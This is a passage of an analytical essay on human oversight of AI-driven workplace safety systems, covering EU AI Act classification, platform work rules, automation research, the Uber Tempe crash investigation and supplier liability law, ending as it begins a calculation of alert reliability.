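The amended Article 4 already applies to AI systems of every risk level. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For a warehouse, this probably means some training on what the cameras miss, which is worth having even without a designated overseer.

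### The same helmet camera, used in two ways

A worker benefits from Articles 14 and 26 only if the system is high-risk. The employment category in Annex III covers systems intended to make decisions about the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or "to monitor and evaluate" their performance and behaviour. The last part seems to cover any camera that checks for helmets.

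The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, put out for consultation in May 2026, give grounds both for and against classifying worker safety systems as high-risk. Paragraph 276 counts adherence to workplace rules as "behaviour", and under the draft either monitoring or evaluating is enough to meet the criterion. But paragraph 277 excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons". Similarly, under footnote 56, devices that measure fatigue, brain waves or heart rate may be high-risk if the employer uses the readings to monitor or evaluate performance, but not if it uses them only for medical or safety reasons.

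The draft doesn't discuss helmet cameras, but its reasoning suggests the following results for one camera model at a factory gate.

| How the camera is used | Likely classification under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A buzzer tells the worker to put on a helmet, and the system keeps no record | Outside the employment category | Its only purpose is safety |
| A supervisor also gets a message and goes to the gate to help | Probably outside | Its only purpose is still safety |
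| The system records who arrived without a helmet, and managers use the record for warnings or dismissal | High-risk | It monitors whether individuals follow rules, for employment purposes |
| The system predicts who is likely to break the rules and assigns jobs accordingly | High-risk | It profiles workers and allocates tasks by their behaviour |

An employer who uses the camera for discipline will therefore need a trained overseer with the authority to overrule it, but one who uses it only to prevent head injuries will not, at least under this category. A camera that only warns can still contribute to a death if people trust it and it fails.

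The exclusion is reasonable because the employment category exists mainly to protect people's livelihoods and rights, and EU safety law already protects them from falling objects. It also gives employers a reason to keep safety footage out of personnel files, which workers have good reason to want. But the AI Act does not guarantee human oversight of safety systems. The general safety duty still applies to the warning-only camera, and it includes a duty under the Framework Directive to consult workers about new technology, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act only requires the employer to inform them.

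Under paragraph 70, a system's classification depends only on its intended purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a manager sign off each warning letter. For the same reason, a camera that only issues warnings stays outside the category even if nobody checks how well it works.

The meaning of "exclusively" will be disputed. For example, an employer might install the camera for safety and then, after a serious accident, use the recording to dismiss somebody. Doing so once might not amount to systematic monitoring, but doing so regularly probably would. Under the guidelines, the purpose that matters is the one the provider intended, and the provider may have sold the system purely as a safety product. In that case, an employer that gives the system a new, high-risk purpose can count as its provider under Article 25 of the Act, with all of a provider's obligations.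 Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share documentation and give technical help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. If the supplier did specify this, an employer that starts using safety footage for discipline could have to prove that the camera's software meets Article 14 without help from the company that wrote it.

These paragraphs are from a draft and could still change, so employers should check whether the Commission has adopted a final version before they rely on them. Even final guidelines would only give the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject that interpretation.

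### Whether another category applies

A system outside the employment category may still be high-risk under Annex III if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that monitors pressure in a gas network to protect people could fall under this provision, but one that monitors a warehouse aisle would not.

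A system can also be high-risk because it recognizes emotions. The Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and Annex III lists permitted emotion-recognition systems as high-risk. So software that an employer used to detect anger in drivers' faces in order to prevent accidents would need human oversight. The Act's recitals classify fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so an ordinary driver-fatigue camera isn't high-risk on this ground.

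The remaining route is product safety law. Under the Omnibus, safety components include those whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety. That would describe most of the systems in the warehouse, but the component must also belong to a product that certain EU laws regulate and that requires third-party assessment. A camera fixed to a wall will often not meet these conditions. AI built into machinery, such as a forklift's automatic brake, follows a separate timetable because the Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, 2026, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*).

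A stand-alone helmet camera that only warns therefore probably falls outside every high-risk category. A gas alarm that simply sounds at a fixed reading probably does too, because it isn't AI as the Act defines it.

### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) goes further for people who find work through an app, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It covers automated monitoring and decision-making whether or not the software counts as AI.

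Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee the effects of individual decisions that these systems take or support, and to evaluate them at least every two years with workers' representatives. The rule covers decisions that a system only supports, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A person must also take any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account. Platforms must have enough staff for this oversight, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent, although a supervisor who stops work in a busy loading bay on a hunch may need this protection more than further training.

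Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions and to a human review of the more serious ones. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. A review on that schedule can help a courier who has lost access to the app, but it is much too slow to help with a hazard on the road.

Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety, including the risk of accidents, check that the safeguards are suitable, and introduce preventive measures. Platforms may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. An app that gave couriers the same delivery times in heavy snow as in good weather would be an obvious case. Unlike Articles 10 and 11, Article 12 protects only people in an employment relationship. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* notes that the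 directive creates a presumption of employment, which platforms can rebut, so Article 12 may protect more couriers.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still urging them to act (*EU*, 2026). Until a country implements the directive, its workers generally can't enforce it against a private company.

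### Proposals to extend the rules to other workers

Under the directive, a courier has clearer rights to human oversight than a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that the EU should give all workers a common set of rights, whatever technology their employer uses. They want employers to assess a system's effects on health and safety before and throughout its use, and to suspend it if it causes harm. Workers would have a right to independent human review, and employers would remain responsible for software they buy from outside suppliers. They also want unions to bargain over the design of these systems, because workers have little influence if they first hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

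The European Parliament has moved towards this view, though less firmly than it first intended. Its employment committee voted 41 to 6 for new legislation, and Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management* describes a demand for human oversight of all decisions that algorithmic management systems make or support. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Pape writes that Parliament called for a directive, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reports that members removed the call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right.

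The Commission's reply in March 2026 avoided saying what it would propose, and Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes a parliamentary source who called the reply "real doublespeak". The Commission then included algorithmic management in its consultation on a Quality Jobs Act, which ran until 28 September. According to Pape, the European Trade Union Confederation wants rules based on a "human in control" principle, while BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness.

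*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes leaked drafts of the Act that would stop employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. Two of the three drafts that Politico saw make exceptions for safety, which would matter to an employer that uses a headband to detect fatigue. One draft also requires a person to make the final decision on dismissals and discipline, according to *欧盟拟立法限制AI处理员工脑数据，防范职场脑力监控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Politico's reporting. None of the leaked provisions in these accounts would require anyone to oversee a helmet camera that only warns. The Commission was due to present the Act on 15 December 2026. The text may change before the Commission adopts it, and Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it.

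## The view that human oversight puts blame on people with little control

When an employer names someone to oversee an automated system, that person becomes an obvious one to blame if the system fails. Critics of oversight rules think this is a serious problem because the overseer often has little control over what happens. They argue that automation makes the overseer's job harder than it looks, and that the managers and suppliers who chose the system benefit when attention focuses on the overseer.

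### Why overseeing a machine is hard

The classic version of the argument comes from process plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable tend to automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of remaining jobs. These include the hardest job, taking over when the automatic controls can't handle a situation.

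Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot the target and swing back and forth around it. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this skill. Something is usually wrong with the process when a person has to take over, so the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that chance.

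Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research finding that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the employer installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check those decisions in real time, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

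How far this argument applies to safety alerts depends on the job. A forklift driver who hears a buzzer is already driving, so their skills stay fresh and they know what the truck is doing. The argument applies much more to a supervisor who monitors alerts on a bank of screens, or to a driver whose truck normally brakes by itself.

Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the control room. The paper suggests giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical, and designing systems so that their failures are obvious. It also suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. Cutting the training budget to pay for a new system would go against this advice.

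### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense.

One example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks,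 and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, stalling the plane. The stall warning then made recovery harder. When the plane's angle became extreme enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. This matters to anyone designing a workplace alarm, since a worker will reasonably take silence to mean that things are improving.

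Elish doesn't deny that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, but objects that public explanations tend to stop there. Airbus, for example, already knew that the sensors could ice up and was beginning to replace them, but news reports gave this much less prominence than the pilots' errors.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain, and investigators had worked on the fault for months before the story became public. This suggests that people are most likely to blame the wrong party soon after a sudden, well-publicised accident, when the operator's mistake is obvious but nobody has yet examined the software.

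A few accidents chosen to illustrate the problem can't show how common it is. Elish also focuses on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and makes the critics' case against the rules themselves. Green argues, based largely on experiments on automation bias and similar errors, that people mostly can't do what the rules expect of them. Green also argues that the rules make it easier to adopt flawed systems and harder to hold anyone senior to account for them, and thinks this would be true even if overseers did their job well.

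Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that makes a lot of mistakes. Opponents object, and the agency replies that a person will check every result. This reassures people enough for the agency to go ahead without fixing the algorithm. When a mistake gets through, the agency can say that the person failed to check.

In a similar case in Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to put such a poor system into use.

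The same thing could happen in the illustrative warehouse. Some staff are uneasy about the dangerous encounters that the cameras miss. The manager replies that drivers are always in control of their trucks, and then takes down a barrier to speed up loading. The drivers chose neither the cameras nor the open aisle, but after an accident people will probably first ask why the driver didn't stop.

Green's argument doesn't fully apply to worker safety alerts. Green writes about algorithms that help officials make decisions such as who gets bail. If a court rejects a bad algorithm, a judge still makes the decision, but if a warehouse rejects an imperfect proximity alarm, the driver has no alarm, which may be worse. Green's objection is therefore strongest when an employer removes a better protection, or avoids installing one, on the grounds that somebody will respond to the alert. Relying on a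 worker to respond doesn't relieve the employer of its non-delegable duty, but it may expose the worker to a disciplinary hearing, bad publicity and perhaps prosecution.

Green proposes keeping human oversight but no longer relying on it as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. If something went wrong, the people who signed the justification would be much harder to overlook.

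### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case is unusual for a discussion of worker safety because the woman was a member of the public, and the worker, who was the operator in the driver's seat, was unhurt. But the operator's job was to watch an automated system and step in if it failed, which is the job that the critics worry about.

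The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash in detail.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
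| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about a second before impact |
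| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Steered left, too late |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to watch for them.

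Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the hold, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within a set limit. By then the collision could not be avoided within that limit, and the engineers had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact. The design relied on the operator in an emergency but did not alert her when the hold began.

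The car, a Volvo, came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

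The evidence against the operator was also strong. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. A single response doesn't prove much, but it suggests that she did react to alerts, and that an alert at the start of the hold, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for her.

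### What the safety board found and what followed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors on the company's side: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were the victim's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

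Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, while competitors such as General Motors' Cruise used two. Uber said a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone, but the second person had also watched the road.

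The board says that it doesn't assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases. But the order of its findings supports Elish's point, since anyone who reads only the first sentence will learn that the crash happened because a worker was looking at her phone. Later in the report, the board calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If it was typical, Uber should have expected and planned for it.

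The operator also came under suspicion early. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief telling a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that he would not rule out charges against her. In November 2019, KNAU's *New Report Issued In Fatal Crash Involving Self-Driving Car In Tempe* (2019) reported that the county attorney's office had not decided whether to charge her, so she had faced possible prosecution for some 20 months after the crash.

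Uber also suspended her, then laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. KQED reported that Uber's withdrawal from Arizona eliminated about 300 jobs, including those of backup drivers. By December, Uber was testing on public roads again, in Pittsburgh.

### Workers' concern about monitoring

Workers have raised a similar worry about safety technology in ordinary workplaces. According to EU-OSHA's 2024 policy brief *Smart digital systems to improve workers' safety and health*, their concerns typically include a transfer of responsibility for safety from employers to workers and the use of the data to measure performance. The brief draws partly on interviews with a self-selected group, so it doesn't show how many workers share these concerns. EU-OSHA advises employers to address the concerns from the start.

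Collecting more data can make a worker's part in an accident much easier to prove than the employer's. An alert log may show that a driver had four seconds' warning and didn't brake, which looks damning at a disciplinary hearing. The same log probably won't show that a manager had set the drivers' targets too high for them to stop at every alert.

Workers can share this concern without wanting less human control. For example, the European unions' call for a "human in control" principle fits the critics' view if control means more than being the person who has to respond.

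### Replies to the critics

The Tempe operator could take control of the car at any moment by braking or steering, and Uber had trained her and forbidden phone use. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Watching television at 45 mph is still a choice, even if boredom makes it more tempting. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. Blaming the operator doesn't require excusing Uber, because both can be seriously at fault.

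Taking people out of the car would have been a poor solution for a system this immature. The board found that Uber had already weakened its protection by removing the second operator. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its cars to 25 mph. These changes increased both human oversight and automatic protection, and the operator could not have made them herself.

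Supporters of oversight can also reply that the problem is oversight without the authority and time to act. This is probably their best reply, but authority and time are separate requirements, and authority is of little use without time. In Tempe, the operator had full authority over the car but had 1.2 seconds to use it after the software recognised the emergency. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to have authority but doesn't mention time.

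As a rough guide, Bainbridge says a person can shut down a process manually if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The threshold is harder to set in other workplaces, but a distracted driver with two seconds' warning clearly needs an automatic response.

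Overseers may also need better protection from unfair discipline. The Platform Work Directive protects staff who override an automated decision, but the critics worry mostly about staff who fail to override one. Before disciplining someone for this, an employer could check whether they had a usable warning and enough time to act, and whether others in the same job do any better. The last check would have been revealing at Uber, which caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom looked at the recordings. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine, and during the same period began sending operators out alone.

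## The view that makers and suppliers should carry more of the responsibility

Uber built the software that its operator in Tempe was watching, so the same company chose the one-second hold and sent operators out alone. Most employers buy their systems from another company, which has made the main design choices before installation. Those who want suppliers to carry more responsibility point out that customers often cannot inspect these choices, let alone change them.

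A camera supplier picks the images its software learns from, sets the default threshold for an alert and sends out updates. If few of the images show people crouching, the software will tend to miss people in that position, and the customer may learn this only after a near miss. Suppose an update cuts the detection rate in the illustrative warehouse from 95% to 90%. The cameras would then miss one dangerous encounter every shift instead of one every two shifts. But alerts would fall by only about half an alert per shift, out of some 200, so nobody reading the log would notice. The supplier could have caught the problem by running the new version on old footage.

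Another argument is that suppliers can fix failures at lower cost than their customers can. A supplier with 300 customers can see failures at all of their sites and fix the cause once, while each customer sees only its own. If suppliers paid for more of the harm these failures cause, they would have more reason to look for them.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may be fairly answerable for what a learning system does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the traditional rule that people who operate a machine as its manual describes are responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't work as specified, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Both parts of the rule depend on control over the machine, and everyone has less control when the machine keeps learning after installation.

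One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building told it to do so. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer or anyone in the building responsible.

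Mpedi and Marwala apply a similar idea to workplaces in the United Nations University's *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries* (2025). They ask whether, when an AI system malfunctions and injures a worker, the employer is at fault for using it, the developer is at fault for programming it, or everyone will write the injury off as an "unfortunate algorithmic error". They suggest treating developers like car makers that sell faulty brakes, and they propose an insurance fund for injured workers. Because the companies that use automation would pay into the fund, it would help compensate workers but would not make suppliers more careful.

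The usual reply is that choosing to use a system makes someone answerable for it. An employer that installs cameras knowing they miss one dangerous encounter in 20 has accepted that risk on the pedestrians' behalf, even if it can't predict which encounter the cameras will miss. Matthias anticipates a similar argument and says that statistics about how well lifts perform are no guarantee against errors, so they don't help to assign responsibility. This is hard to accept for workplace safety, because employers have to inspect their ladders even though nobody can predict which one will break.

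Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, but the employer's legal duty remains even if nobody deserves blame for a particular missed pedestrian. So the gap, where it exists, is mainly in blame. It is also narrower for software that learns only before it goes on sale, since the supplier can test the finished version.

The gap argument doesn't really support holding suppliers responsible, because if it is right, neither the manufacturer nor the operator is to blame. However, Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a system without properly advertising its dangers. The case for supplier responsibility builds on that concession, because the supplier controls the testing, warnings and updates even though it may not control each output.

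### Supplier duties in British and Australian safety law

In Britain, section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already places safety duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when people set, use, clean or maintain it. They must also arrange any necessary testing, give customers adequate information about safe use, and update that information if a serious risk becomes known.

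These duties cover only matters within the supplier's control. A supplier's duty can also be reduced, to a reasonable extent, if the customer undertakes in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe. An employer should therefore read any such undertaking carefully before signing it.

Sections 22 to 26 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act place similar duties on designers, manufacturers, importers, suppliers and installers. Section 272 voids any contract term meant to exclude or transfer a duty under the Act, so a supplier can't pass its duty to the customer by contract.

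Both statutes fit warning systems imperfectly. They deal with equipment or "plant", which clearly includes a camera unit but may not include an online service that drafts risk assessments. A supplier could also argue that its camera is safe to use and that the forklift causes the injuries. That argument has limits, because British courts convicted the maker of a safety switch, as well as companies that ran the site, after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. But section 6 works through prosecution, and an injured worker cannot sue for a breach of it.

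### The EU Product Liability Directive

Injured workers in the EU will have a more direct way to claim against manufacturers. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for death or injury caused by a defective product, without requiring proof of carelessness. It counts software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products, so it will apply to many workplace cameras for years. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

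A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This answers the argument that only the forklift is dangerous, but it doesn't make every missed hazard a defect. A supplier that clearly advertised a 95% detection rate could argue that nobody was entitled to expect 100%. A worker would have a better claim if the camera missed someone standing in good light, or if its real detection rate was 80%.

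The worker must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the supplier's software. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the supplier fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective.
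- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence leaves a small version of Matthias's responsibility gap in place.

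A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but this exemption doesn't apply if the defect was caused by a software update under the manufacturer's control or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The supplier whose update lowered the warehouse's detection rate could therefore be liable even if the original version worked well.

The directive also prevents the supplier from reducing the worker's compensation on the grounds that somebody else was also at fault. If the cameras were defective and the employer had removed a barrier, the pedestrian could still claim the full amount from the supplier. But the injured person's own fault can reduce the payment, so a driver who ignored an alert and got hurt might receive less. An employer that develops a system for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

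### The Machinery Regulation

The Product Liability Directive helps people after an injury. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) governs what manufacturers must do before they sell a machine, and it applies from 20 January 2027. It treats separately sold software as a safety component if the software performs a safety function for a machine and would endanger people if it failed. Software that brakes a forklift would probably qualify. A wall camera that only sounds a buzzer is a harder case, because it may not be a component of any machine.

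Manufacturers must remove hazards where they can, then add protective measures, and then inform users about the remaining risks, an order close to the hierarchy of controls. They must also design machines with ergonomic principles in mind, including "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Bainbridge criticized jobs that required this kind of monitoring 40 years earlier.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need assessment by an outside body. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The outside body may examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit individually.

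The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term can cover any component built on machine learning, even if it stops learning before sale, because its behaviour evolved during training. A narrower reading covers only components that keep changing in use. Under that reading, a forklift brake that uses a fixed, trained model might avoid compulsory outside assessment, even though its mistakes could be just as hard to explain as those of a model that keeps changing.

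For self-evolving control systems, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep it for one year. Under the regulation, this record is only for showing the authorities that the machine complies. A worker generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive, so the most useful data could be gone before the claim starts. The worker's lawyer would be wise to immediately ask the supplier and employer to preserve it.

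The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them. The result will depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements.

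The requirements to be carried over cover system design (including human oversight), quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They do not include Article 26, which requires employers to assign a competent overseer. An employer using an AI-controlled forklift brake will have no such duty under the AI Act unless the system is also high-risk for another reason, such as monitoring workers' performance. The EU has in effect put most of its AI-specific rules for machinery on the maker.

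The change may affect few products at first. The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and its Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reports the UK government's view that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold.

### Why injured American workers sue suppliers

In the United States, an injured worker often has a stronger reason to sue the supplier than to argue about the employer's mistakes. State workers' compensation systems pay medical costs and part of the worker's lost wages without requiring proof that the employer was at fault. In return, the worker usually gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence. The rules vary by state and have exceptions, such as when an employer deliberately caused the harm.

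This bargain doesn't normally protect the company that made the equipment. A worker hit by a forklift can collect compensation through the employer's insurance and also sue the maker of a defective proximity alarm. The lawsuit can include damages for pain and suffering, which workers' compensation generally doesn't cover. If the worker wins, the employer's insurer can often recover some of what it paid.

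This divides responsibility rather arbitrarily. The supplier may face a jury over a slightly defective alarm, while the employer that removed the barrier pays through its insurance premiums and perhaps a regulator's fine. Some states let juries assign part of the fault to the employer even though the worker can't sue it, which reduces the supplier's share but can leave the worker with less compensation. The worker still has to prove a defect or negligence, and state courts have not settled when software by itself counts as a product.

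### What "decision support" means

Suppliers often describe their products as tools that help people decide. In *An ethical approach*, a blog post from the safety-software company Intenseye, Yönet (2025) calls the company's AI "decision support" and says that it flags risks while safety professionals make the decisions. Yönet presents this as both an ethical choice and a way of "reducing potential liabilities".

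The label is justified because an alert doesn't stop a forklift, and a customer who thinks it does could get someone killed. Yönet also says the company explains and records each alert, which would help the person reviewing it.

But the label describes only what happens after an alert. Before that, the software has already selected which moments of video a safety manager will see. If it misses a pedestrian, the manager has nothing to review, so the supplier can't sensibly say that the manager made the final decision.

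The label also has limited legal effect. In its draft guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission says a provider's stated purpose helps determine whether a system performs a safety function. But a system can also count as a safety component because its failure would endanger people, whatever its stated purpose. The draft's example is software that times lift doors. A supplier might sell it for efficiency, but it could injure someone if it malfunctioned.

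A contract between the supplier and the employer might cap what the supplier owes the employer, or make the employer reimburse the supplier for workers' claims. The Product Liability Directive stops a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but that rule doesn't cover who bears the cost afterwards. A small employer could therefore buy a system it can't inspect and also agree to pay for the supplier's mistakes. Before signing, it should at least ask for the system's detection rate in conditions like its own, notice of updates and access to the data after an accident.

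### What only the employer knows

Employers can fairly object to some of these proposals on the grounds that the supplier doesn't know the site as the people who work there do. Yönet accepts that safety professionals understand "the intricacies of their specific environments". The same objection applies to employers who want to blame the supplier for everything. A supplier that had to answer for every accident would need to control the customer's site, which neither company would want.

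The more persuasive version of the supplier view divides responsibility according to what each company can control. The supplier should answer for its training data, default settings, updates and the honesty of its performance figures, and the employer for where it puts the cameras, what it does about alerts, and whether it uses alerts in place of a barrier. Some failures will involve both companies. If the supplier knew that its software did badly in low light and the employer knew that its aisle was dark, each had half the information needed to prevent the accident, and a duty to share it would probably do more good than a lawsuit.

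This division of responsibility does not conflict with the employer's non-delegable duty, because two companies can each be fully answerable to the same worker. It mainly changes who has a reason to fix the software.

### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement between the four views comes down largely to these questions:

- Do people respond well enough to alerts for an overseer to be a real safeguard?
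- Does an ignored alert prove that a worker was careless, that the employer knew about a danger and left it alone, or that the system gave so many false alarms that ignoring them was normal?
- Who answers when the system gives no warning or gives bad advice?
- Which decisions need a person?

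## How reliably people respond to safety alerts

When the buzzer sounds in the example warehouse, the driver has a second or two to decide whether to brake. Braking unnecessarily wastes time, so the decision will depend partly on how often past alerts signalled real danger. A short calculation shows that this proportion is much lower than most people would expect from a system that detects 95% of dangerous encounters.

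### How many of the alerts are real

Let *p* be the share of encounters that are dangerous, *h* the detection rate (the share of dangerous encounters that set off an alert), and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless encounters that do). Then the share of alerts that are real is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

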